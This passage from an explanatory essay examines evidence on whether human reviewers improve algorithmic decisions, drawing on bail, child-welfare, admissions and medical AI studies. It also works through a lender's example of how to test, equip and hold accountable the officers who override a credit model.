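More fundamentally, the judges may not have been trying to do what the researchers measured. The law in that city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so that is a fair standard, but a judge who quietly gave weight to a defendant's children would look unskilled by it. When the researchers gave more weight to serious crimes than to missed court dates, 91 per cent of judges underperformed. The judges also generally made up their minds from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, so the finding is about people who review paperwork quickly, as many loan officers do.

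A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to suggest the opposite. Kosuke Imai and colleagues introduced it in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) as the first real-world trial of its kind. In randomly chosen cases, the judge received risk scores from a tool called the Public Safety Assessment and a recommendation to require cash bail or to release the person on a signature. In the others, the judge decided without them. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial's interim data in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) and published the analysis in *PNAS* in September 2025.

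Randomisation let the researchers calculate the difference in errors between the two groups of cases without knowing the total in either. Both groups contained about the same share of people who would behave well if released, so if judges with the score released ten fewer of these people, they must have required bail from ten more. Seeing the recommendation raised the judges' agreement with it from about 70 to 75.5 per cent of cases, but made no significant difference to their accuracy.

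No cases went to the algorithm alone, so the researchers could only estimate a range for how its decisions would have compared with the judges'. The range was narrow enough to show that the algorithm would have required bail unnecessarily more often than the judges did. The researchers then varied how bad one error was assumed to be relative to the other, as in the lender's rule. Judges were the better choice if an unnecessary bail requirement was at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date, or at least 0.35 times as bad as a new violent crime. Below those ratios, the researchers couldn't tell which was better.

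The two studies conflict less than they appear to. In the Dane County cases where the judge saw no score, the algorithm recommended cash bail for 36 per cent of people and the judge required it for 25 per cent. Much of the algorithm's disadvantage may have come from a strict but adjustable cut-off. Angelova and colleagues removed the difference in strictness by comparing judges with the algorithm at equal release rates. The trial shows that the Dane County judges were right not to follow the recommendations as they stood, but not that they were better than the algorithm at telling risky defendants from safe ones.

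### When the score itself is wrong

A reviewer might be slightly less accurate than the model in most cases and still be the only one to notice when it breaks, so accuracy over thousands of ordinary cases may be a poor measure of a reviewer's value. An accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to study whether reviewers notice such failures.

Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. From August 2016 they saw a score from 1 to 20 estimating the risk to the children, and they needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss the highest-risk calls. The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the software had calculated some scores from incorrect inputs. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those the staff had seen.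 Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

The staff didn't know about the fault, but they had listened to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had other evidence that could conflict with the score. An officer with the nurse's full repayment history could likewise have caught the address-format error that led to her being refused.

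The study is limited evidence for overrides. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and De-Arteaga and colleagues defined a mistake as a departure from the score the tool should have shown, regardless of what happened to the child. People also don't always catch the worst errors. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to step in when recommendations were least accurate.

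Lee and colleagues ran a field experiment at a selective US university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. They built two models using slightly different historical data. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they placed more than 70 per cent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, the admissions officer saw the score from one randomly selected model. Showing the officer the more favourable score didn't meaningfully raise an applicant's probability of admission, even when the models disagreed a great deal.

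This is good for an applicant who happens to get the harsher of two equally defensible scores. It is less clearly good for the university, because an officer who ignored the score altogether would produce the same result and couldn't benefit from a score that was right. The university had intended the scores only as a rough guide to which files to read first. We can't tell from the experiment whether the officers chose well, because admissions decisions have no agreed right answer.

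Some overrides have an aim other than accuracy. Lee and colleagues describe an analysis of the Allegheny hotline by Cheng and colleagues, which found that the gap between the rates at which the county investigated Black and white children was 9 per cent with staff deciding, but would have been 20 per cent under the algorithm alone. A test that counts only wrong predictions would not measure this improvement.

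### Doctors with AI and AI without doctors

Older experiments gave little reason to expect people to improve on a good model. In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen found that people who saw a risk score still made worse predictions than the score alone. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts a trial from the same year in which 50 physicians diagnosed difficult cases. Those with a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

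In more recent trials, doctors gain more from AI but still tend to do worse than the AI alone. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians worked on diagnoses with a system that compared its opinion with theirs and commented on the differences. They averaged 75 per cent with their usual resources, 85 per cent when the system gave its opinion first, and 82 per cent when they gave theirs first. The AI alone scored 90 per cent, but the trial was too small to establish that this lead was more than chance.

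*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports data from which override accuracy can be calculated. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw an answer from an AI system called CORA, with its sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

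The published counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases (87.5 per cent). When physicians gave a final answer that differed from CORA's, they were right 31 times and wrong at least 67 times, an accuracy of at most 32 per cent. They needed 50 per cent to break even if all errors count equally. They would have answered 36 more questions correctly by always accepting CORA's answer.

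When CORA was wrong, the physicians who had started with the right answer usually kept it if they thought none of CORA's sources supported its answer (23 of 25). Only 8 of 23 kept it if they thought a source did.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since extended) reports a randomised study that was closer to everyday practice. In it, 101 US physicians wrote management plans for cases modelled on real requests for a specialist's advice. Each physician handled two cases with conventional resources, two with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. Specialists had rated the possible actions in each case for benefit and harm. AI improved the physicians' plans modestly, but physicians using it still scored below the leading models working alone.

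The physicians' main failing was to leave out good suggestions from the AI. If they had added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and GPT-5.4 as they had used it. The physicians were therefore contributing things the AI had missed. Combining ideas this way is harder in lending. A treatment plan can include suggestions from both the physician and the AI, but a loan officer who disagrees with the model must either approve or refuse the loan.

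| Study and task | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *From Tool to Teammate*, diagnosis | 75% | 82% or 85% | 90% |
| Chanda and colleagues, dermatology questions | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Wu and colleagues, management plans | Lowest | In between | Highest, for leading models |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues, bail | No significant difference from people with AI | No significant difference from people alone | Worse, with more needless bail |

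People and AI together can do better than either alone. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, a single-centre study, 30 healthcare professionals rated the medical validity of texts about end-of-life care. An estimated 85 per cent of ratings were 4 or higher for AI drafts revised by a physician, compared with 65 per cent for texts by physicians alone and 53 per cent for texts by AI alone. Editing lets the physician keep what is good in a draft and fix the rest. However, *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 healthcare studies, in which teams outperformed both the clinician and the AI less often than expected.

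### Why the results differ

To improve on a model's decisions, a reviewer needs to know something the model doesn't. For the dermatology questions, the physicians had no patient to examine and saw only the text that CORA also had. The hotline staff, by contrast, had heard the call. In the bail study, the better and worse judges used the recorded facts in much the same way and overrode the algorithm about equally often, but they differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and ability to pay, while the worse judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

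Such information is common in court. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in the Houston area. Simple rules could reproduce most of them, but between 2 and 33 per cent of each magistrate's rulings fitted no good model of that magistrate's behaviour. The researchers read the records for a sample of these, and every one involved an error in the data, charges from another county that the data left out, or some detail of the case that appeared only in the hearing. These findings show where to look for useful disagreement, though they don't show that the rulings were right. A loan officer can learn about the nurse's eleven years with a credit card by phoning her, but is unlikely to learn anything by rereading the screen that produced the score.

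Individuals also differ widely, so an average is misleading. When Angelova and colleagues split each bail judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, judges who did better in the first half tended to do better in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for chance. Years of experience didn't predict who would do well. The only background that did was police work, and former officers were less likely to be among the better judges. In Houston, the same magistrate treated two similar cases alike 76 per cent of the time, while two different magistrates did so only about 55 per cent of the time.

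Experience may not have helped because judges lack feedback on mistaken detentions, although none of these studies tested this directly. The feedback they do get can mislead them. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the bail study, reports that after weaker judges heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by as much as about 12 percentage points. The better judges showed no such drop.

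Fear of blame distorts overrides too, as Albright's Kentucky study suggested. McLaughlin and Spiess model a decision-maker who suffers an extra personal cost when a departure from the recommendation goes wrong. Suppose c = 1, so the lender wants an approval whenever repayment is more likely than not. If the officer's extra cost from a failed override equals the cost of the bad loan, the officer will wait for a two-thirds chance of repayment before overriding a refusal. The officer's overrides will look very accurate, but many good customers whose chance of repayment is between one-half and two-thirds will be refused.

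The strength of the model matters at least as much as the skill of the reviewer. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI in criminal courts, reports that pretrial risk tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 at separating people who go on to misbehave from those who don't, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A capable judge therefore has plenty of room to improve on their predictions. Current medical models leave reviewers much less room. CORA used a fairly modest open-weight model in the trial, and a version using GPT-5 answered 93 per cent of a larger set of dermatology questions correctly.

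A reviewer who helped with one model can do harm with a better one, even if the reviewer's habits stay the same. Reviewer A approves 60 per cent of the good customers who reach the review pile and 10 per cent of the bad ones. If the lender buys a better model, and only 100 of its 1,000 recommended refusals are wrong, A will approve 60 good customers and 90 future defaulters. The share of A's overrides that are correct falls from 60 to 40 per cent, and the overrides raise the number of errors from 100 to 130. Evidence that reviewers helped with last year's model is therefore little reason to expect that they will help with this year's.

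This applies to ordinary errors of prediction, but a stronger model can still be badly wrong when its input is wrong, like the zeros in Allegheny County. A person with another source of information may be the first to notice the error.

### Testing the lender's reviewers

A lender can run an experiment, so it doesn't need the methods of the bail studies. Each month it randomly splits the 1,000 applications that the software recommends refusing into two groups of 500. A reviewer decides the first group. In the second, the software approves as many applicants as the reviewer did, starting with the highest scores. The lender then compares how well the two sets of borrowers repay. It doesn't need to know whether the refused applicants would have repaid, because the two groups were alike at the start and the same number were refused in each.

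Reviewer A would approve about 100 people in the first group, of whom 60 would repay. If 42 of the 100 people the software would approve repay, A is noticing something that the score doesn't capture. Reviewer B would approve about 70, of whom 30 would repay. The software would do slightly better under the earlier assumption about the highest-scoring applicants, so the lender would do as well by moving its cut-off as by relying on B.

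One month isn't enough to judge B. With 140 overrides, chance alone could easily move a measured accuracy of 43 per cent by eight points in either direction, so B's true accuracy might be the 50 per cent that c = 1 requires. A year of overrides would narrow the margin to between two and three points, but the lender would also have to wait for the loans to succeed or fail. Angelova and colleagues had about 600 cases per judge in the bail study and still found most estimates for individual judges too imprecise to rely on. A lender with many officers will know whether they help as a group much sooner than it will know which individual officers help.

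If the differences between officers turn out to be large, a single rule for everyone is wasteful. The lender could let officers like A override freely and ask officers like B to refer their doubts to A. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, and look separately at overrides where the officer had obtained new information, since an officer who adds nothing on routine files may be very good at spotting corrupted ones.

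A lender may reasonably keep a reviewer who fails the test, because someone has to hear objections and explain refusals, but the reviewer can do both without unrestricted authority to overrule the model. With B deciding, the lender makes 20 more errors a month than it would using the model alone, and it should be able to explain how the people affected benefit in return.

### Who chooses c

None of these tests can determine c. Suppose a good loan earns the lender $1,000 and a bad one loses it $2,000. If only the lender's money counts, c is 1,000/2,000, or 0.5, and even A's overrides aren't worth having. But a wrongly refused applicant may have to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. If that costs the applicant $1,000, a wrongful refusal does $2,000 of damage and c rises to 1. If the applicant instead loses a flat, and someone values that loss at $5,000, c is 3 and both reviewers' overrides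 are worth having.

Counting the effects on the borrower can also lower c. A person who defaults may end up with debt collectors and a damaged credit record, which makes a wrongful approval worse than the lender's accounts suggest. People who have had such debts may disagree with people who have been refused a home about how bad each error is, and repayment data won't resolve the disagreement. Bail decisions raise the same problem with higher stakes, since someone has to say how many needless detentions are as bad as one violent crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of a risk threshold "a normative rather than an empirical matter".

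The lender has already chosen a value for c, perhaps without noticing. If the model's estimates are sound, a cut-off that refuses everyone with less than a 50 per cent chance of repaying treats the two errors as equally serious, which means c = 1. The committee that set the cut-off is therefore the natural body to decide c, and one named member should have to defend the figure to applicants and regulators. Reviewers should then use the same figure. Otherwise an officer who privately uses c = 3 will keep overriding a committee that uses c = 1, and the lender will record disagreements about how much a refusal hurts as prediction errors. An officer who thinks the committee has undervalued the applicants' losses should argue for a different figure before the committee, because a change there would apply to all 1,000 applicants.

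## Giving the reviewer the means to disagree

A reviewer who shares the committee's view of the costs can still let a mistaken refusal through. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, cite four things an effective overseer needs: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to do so, control over their attention, and the motivation to do the job properly. A lender can undermine all four without meaning to. Requiring a manager's consent for approvals weakens the officer's power to intervene, a screen that shows only a score gives the officer too little knowledge to see when to do so, and reviewing a thousand similar cases a month wears down attention and motivation.

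### Why reviewers accept wrong recommendations

Automation bias takes two forms. People follow a machine's wrong advice, and they miss problems that the machine didn't flag.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical reasoning, describes two experiments on how AI errors affect people who read mammograms. In one, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. In the other, ten British breast-screening readers looked at cancers that an AI system had missed. They detected a median of 71 per cent without the system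 and 39 per cent with it. Both experiments contained far more errors than a working system would make, and no patient's care depended on the answers, so they are better evidence that a bias towards the AI's answer exists than of its usual size.

Experience helps reviewers resist AI errors, though not always enough. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 63.3 per cent of a set of brain scans as unremarkable when working alone, but only 23.3 per cent when the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm on them. The ratings of very experienced readers didn't change. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in breast imaging, found that misleading AI output nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage trainees on malignant cases, while the accuracy of advanced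 trainees held steady. A lender that assigns review to its most junior staff is therefore choosing the people most likely to defer to the AI.

A short course may not solve this. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI. Those given advice with planted errors still reasoned less accurately than those given the unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done even worse without the course.

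Some of this deference has little to do with AI. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice did similar harm whether physicians thought it came from an AI or a human expert. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right answer when the mistaken first opinion came from AI rather than from a colleague. A manager who checks the loan officer's work may therefore defer to the officer much as the officer defers to the model.

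Anchoring is a related problem, in which a number pulls later estimates towards itself. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) tested whether the pull is stronger when people see the number before the evidence. On its index, 0 means that someone repeated the number and 1 means that the number had no effect. The average was 0.51 when the number came first and 0.68 when it came afterwards. Suppose the model gives an applicant a 40 per cent chance of repaying, but the file supports 60 per cent. At those averages, an officer who saw the model's number first would estimate about 50 per cent, and one who read the file first about 54.

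Lack of time makes either effect harder to resist, because checking is slower than agreeing. In the workshops that Faas, Kerstan and colleagues ran, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops didn't measure how many wrong marks participants accepted as a result.

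Reviewers may also lack information about the model itself. According to Sánchez, hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors hadn't recognised how badly it performed because each saw its alerts one patient at a time. A loan officer who sees one score at a time is in the same position. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, adds that people defer more as an output becomes harder to check. Software that explains the score may not solve the problem, since Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation can increase trust without helping anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

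Reviewers may also face penalties for disagreeing. Some are formal, such as the manager's approval that Michigan's consultant wanted examiners to obtain. Others come from the fear of blame. Sánchez notes that a doctor may be liable for following a wrong recommendation and also for rejecting a correct one. The doctor may find it easier to defend having followed the system. The closest measurement of this effect is probably Albright's finding that Kentucky judges became more lenient once a recommendation gave them cover from blame. But the Allegheny County hotline staff often departed from wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's consent, so a penalty doesn't always stop people with good evidence from disagreeing.

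Finally, the work is dull. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz et al., 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with 159 students. The tutors disliked the repetition and couldn't see whether their corrections changed anything. A redesigned screen let them share cases with one another and choose which conversations to review. Both features helped, but the tutors still doubted that their work mattered, because the problem lay in what happened to their corrections afterwards.

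### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A reviewer who relies on a model for long enough may become worse at judging without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres then switched the software on or off according to the date. The researchers compared examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

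Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). After it was introduced, when they worked without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 per cent). The fall of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

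More work and less time per patient could also have produced the fall, without any loss of skill. Zhou (2025), in a specialist's commentary titled *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find. Doctors may also have been busier in the second period, which included at least 1,382 colonoscopies, counting those with AI, compared with 795 in the first.

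A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies performed before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before | With AI | After its removal |
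| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate at the start. The trial was prospective and more than three times as large, which counts in its favour. But the software hadn't improved the experienced doctors' results, so they may never have depended on it. Some of the inexperienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase.

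Loss of skill is therefore a plausible risk but not an established one. It could matter a good deal in lending, where an officer may go years without judging a file that has no score. A new officer may never acquire the skill. However, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a study of only six doctors, found that trainees taught with AI did better in their later colonoscopies.

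### Oversight as cover for a bad system

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, thinks that legal scholars make these problems worse with their usual response, which is to demand more meaningful oversight. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for meaningful human input. He thinks there is no good evidence that people can do what any of these approaches require.

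He argues that when an agency wants to use an algorithm that people have reason to distrust, it calms the critics by promising that a human will oversee the results. But in his view the human can't reliably correct the algorithm, so the reasons for distrust remain. The agency adopts a system that it might otherwise have had to improve or abandon, and when the system does harm, the person nearest to the decision gets the blame.

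Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, when sentencing people. The court worried about the tool's errors and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to show judges a score that can't change any sentence, and that if it can change one, the court still has to explain why a tool it distrusts should have that influence.

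Green's example of shifted blame comes from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. Representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed its operators. The police chief blamed sloppy investigation, and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated better, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to use the system.

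Some people can oversee algorithms. The hotline staff, whom Green mentions as an exception, noticed wrong scores, and about a tenth of the bail judges beat the algorithm. But Green's argument doesn't depend on every reviewer failing. If some reviewers help and others do harm, an agency can't justify a doubtful system just by saying it has reviewers.

The argument about blame is harder to answer, since it would hold even if the reviewers were excellent. Green thinks good oversight can entrench an unjust system by removing one of its critics' objections. A lender could similarly win a regulator's confidence by naming decision owners, and then point to those people when someone asks why it bought the model. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about oversight but share part of this concern. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, they warn that giving people responsibility without the ability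 to prevent harm creates an illusion of control.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about the phrase "human in the loop" in *Humanwashing*. "Humanwashing", like "greenwashing", means describing a product in the most flattering terms while leaving out its drawbacks. In control engineering, the loop is a circuit in which sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machine, and a person can take part in it. In everyday speech, being "in the loop" only means being kept informed. A company that uses the phrase can therefore suggest that someone controls its decisions when that person is only told about them.

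Wilson and colleagues advise anyone who meets the phrase to ask whether the human helps while the model is learning or while it is making decisions. If the human helps with decisions, they should ask what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it. If there is no evident effect, Wilson and colleagues say, the human's role is probably humanwashing. These are good questions to put to a vendor, but that conclusion may be hasty. Nobody may have looked for an effect, and an officer who hears objections and explains refusals helps applicants even if the decisions stay the same.

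### Justifying the system before using it

Green would require an agency to publish a written justification and get approval from the public or an elected body before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions.

In its justification, the agency would first address whether the algorithm should be used at all. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the software is, and Green mentions police facial recognition as a candidate. For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs to account for individual circumstances, and how trustworthy tests show the algorithm to be. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, software can make most of the decisions. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people decide by default, and the algorithm may assist only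 where research shows that it improves their decisions.

An agency that wants people and software to work together must also test how well they do so. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on ordinary volunteers, which are quick and harm nobody, then testing the professionals who will do the job, and continuing to monitor after launch. As examples of approval processes, he points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's consent to use surveillance technology, and to the US procedure in which federal agencies publish a proposed rule and respond to comments.

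This rightly puts the burden of proof on the people who chose the system and have the resources to test it. It also makes it harder for them to blame an operator later. Publication could have helped in the Robodebt case, where the proposal to ministers mentioned neither averaging nor the legal obstacle. A lawyer outside government could have spotted both in an honest public document. But the officials who misled their colleagues might also have written a misleading justification, so someone independent would need access to the underlying method.

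A small council can't easily run the two rounds of experiments that Green proposes, and results from volunteers may not carry over to professionals. The evidence also goes out of date, because a reviewer who improves on one model's decisions may make its successor's worse. Leaving decisions to people until the research is done is also unsafe when they make more mistakes than the software would. Green shows that other public bodies already use similar approval procedures, but he doesn't show that approval leads to better decisions, which is the kind of evidence he requires for human oversight.

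No council votes on a private bank's credit model, but the lender can still adopt most of the first stage by having one named member of its committee sign a justification that includes test results for the model alone, the officers alone, and the two together. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three aims the test could have: showing that officers can take over when the system fails, that they can catch its errors, or that officers and the system do better together than either does alone. The last is the most demanding, and a lender that needs only an emergency fallback shouldn't have to prove it. The signed document would make the committee member, rather than the loan officer, answerable for the decision to use the model.

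### What the lender can change

The caseload comes first, because most of the other measures take time. Suppose one officer must review all 1,000 recommended refusals and has 130 working hours in the month:

130 × 60 ÷ 1,000 = 7.8 minutes a case.

That has to cover opening the file, reading it, phoning the applicant and recording the decision. At 20 minutes a case, the officer could finish 390 files a month, and the lender would need about 2.6 officers to review them all. At $40 an hour, the extra 203 hours would cost about $8,100 a month. In the earlier example with c = 1, reviewer B made 60 more errors a month than reviewer A. Counting the applicants' losses, each error cost as much as a $2,000 bad loan, for a total of $120,000. Closing a tenth of that gap would pay for the extra time. Nobody has shown that more time would close it, but the lender can find out by giving the officer 20 minutes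 for some randomly chosen files and comparing the results.

If the lender can't afford more officers, its one officer could review 390 files properly. The other 610 refusals would then legally count as automated, and those applicants would need the safeguards that apply to automated decisions. Some of the files the officer reviews should be chosen at random rather than by score, since a corrupted score would send a file to the wrong pile.

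Asking reviewers to make their own judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation is a popular idea, but the evidence for it is mixed. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested it on 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings on X-rays. Eleven saw the AI's flags from the start, and eight had to record their own diagnosis first. On the findings with the most reliable answers, judging first raised accuracy from 62 to 66 per cent when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 96 to 94 per cent when the AI was right. Judging first took no more time overall. The radiologists who did so changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's flags.

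If loan officers behaved the same way, judging first would save about eight more of the 200 good customers and let through about 16 more of the 800 bad loans. By the break-even rule, that trade is worthwhile only if c is above 2. The study was small and these differences could be due to chance, so the calculation only illustrates that judging first can lower accuracy as well as raise it. Everett, Bunning and Chen, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, also found slightly higher accuracy when the AI gave its opinion first.

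*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that professionals record their conclusion, main evidence and confidence before the AI's answer appears. It leaves open whether this reduces harmful reliance or just makes a wrong first impression harder to revise. Either way, the lender can use the record to see when the score changed an officer's mind and whether the change was for the better.

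The screen has to hide the score completely for this to work. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of German clinics, the worklist already showed which scans the AI had classified as normal, and some radiologists used this to decide which software to read them with. If the model is a chatbot, the lender should also hide the officer's opinion from it, because the chatbot may repeat that opinion, which can look like independent confirmation. The Brighter Side of News article *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that when the AI in the trial by Everett and colleagues answered after the doctor, its output included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 per cent of sampled cases, compared with 3 per cent when it answered first.

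Access to the original file is better supported, since the hotline staff who noticed wrong scores could compare them with other evidence. For the lender, the original file means bank statements, letters and the applicant's own explanation, as well as the fields the software extracted from them. An officer who saw only the extracted fields would have learned that the nurse had no credit history, and would have agreed with the model. Providing the documents adds reading time. It also exposes more private information to staff, so the lender should limit who can open them.

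An officer also needs authority to override the model without penalty. Approving and refusing should take the same number of clicks and require the same kind of reason. Sánchez reports advice from Sokol, a writer on medical ethics, that clinicians should be able to justify accepting or rejecting a recommendation by something other than the fact that the system produced it. There is little evidence for any particular rule, and Green lists written reasons and supervisors' approval among the measures that still need evaluation. The drawback is that a reviewer like B will use this freedom to make worse decisions. The lender can limit this by comparing a year of each officer's results with the model's, instead of punishing officers for one loan that went bad.

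The lender can test whether officers are checking the scores by planting wrong ones. It takes the closed file of a borrower who repaid, attaches a false low score, and mixes it in with the real applications. It should plant an equal number of files from borrowers who defaulted, with correct low scores, because otherwise an officer who approved everyone would pass. Twenty of each a month would add about 13 hours of work at 20 minutes a file. If an officer catches 12 of the 20 wrong scores, the true rate could easily be 11 points higher or lower, but after a year the margin shrinks to about three. Officers should know that the lender plants files, but not which ones. The experiments on automation bias used planted errors to measure attention, and don't show that planting them improves it.

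Practising without the model guards against a loss of skill that may not occur. Using closed files rather than live applications avoids depriving applicants of whatever the model adds. Reviewing ten closed files a month without seeing the model's scores would take an officer a little over three hours and would show whether their unaided judgement was getting worse. Sánchez proposes similar audits for doctors but acknowledges that they still need validation. Officers who may have to take over when the model fails have the most reason to practise.

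### When review has become a signature

A lender can usually detect token review from its own records, but each sign may have an innocent explanation that it should check.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Near-total agreement with the model | The model is rarely wrong | Compare the override rate with an estimate of the model's error rate |
| Decisions too quick for anyone to have read the file | Some cases are obvious | Time a colleague reading the same files |
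| Planted errors missed | The errors were too subtle | Give the files to an officer who can't see the score |
| Written reasons that only repeat the score | The score covers everything relevant | Ask for a fact from the original documents |
| First judgements that always give way to the score | The score was right | See which judgement the outcome supported |
| No more overrides than usual after a data fault | The fault affected few people | Look only at the affected files |

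The lender cannot judge the quality of review from a low override rate alone. Suppose it buys a far better model, and only 20 of the model's 1,000 recommended refusals are wrong. An excellent officer would find all 20 and agree with the model 98 per cent of the time. An officer who overrode 20 refusals at random would have the same agreement rate but would probably correct none of the mistakes. With the original model, 98 per cent agreement would leave at least 180 of the 200 good customers refused. The lender therefore needs to know roughly how often the model is wrong before it can tell whether a low override rate comes from careful review, careless review or hardly any review.

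A high override rate doesn't prove diligence either. Green criticises official guidance that treats frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. He argues that people usually make decisions worse when they override algorithms, so calling for more overrides gives only the appearance of quality control. An officer with a target of 50 overrides a month will override 50 decisions, even if the model made only 20 mistakes.

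## Recording disagreement and using it to improve the model

A lender can learn a good deal from what the disagreements were about, but little about a reviewer from the number of overrides. An override can help the lender find a fault in the system, provide a corrected answer for retraining the model, or show that conditions have changed since the developer built it.

Suppose an officer phones the nurse, learns that she has had a credit card for eleven years, and approves her loan. If someone then asks why the model saw no credit history, that one override could lead the lender to trace the problem to the new address format and help every other applicant who has recently moved. Using the override only as a corrected answer to retrain the model would help much less, because one example among thousands will barely change it. The override would serve as a warning only once officers began to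 override refusals of recent movers more often than they used to.

The uses also differ in how accurate the reviewer has to be. An officer may notice a missing credit history and still be wrong to approve the applicant, and a sudden rise in overrides can be informative even if many of them are mistaken. But corrected answers have to be correct, because they become the labels, or answers, attached to training examples. Reviewer B makes more errors than the model alone, so a model trained on B's decisions would learn more mistakes than it would from its own output. Reviewer A's decisions would make better labels, though 160 in every 1,000 would still be wrong.

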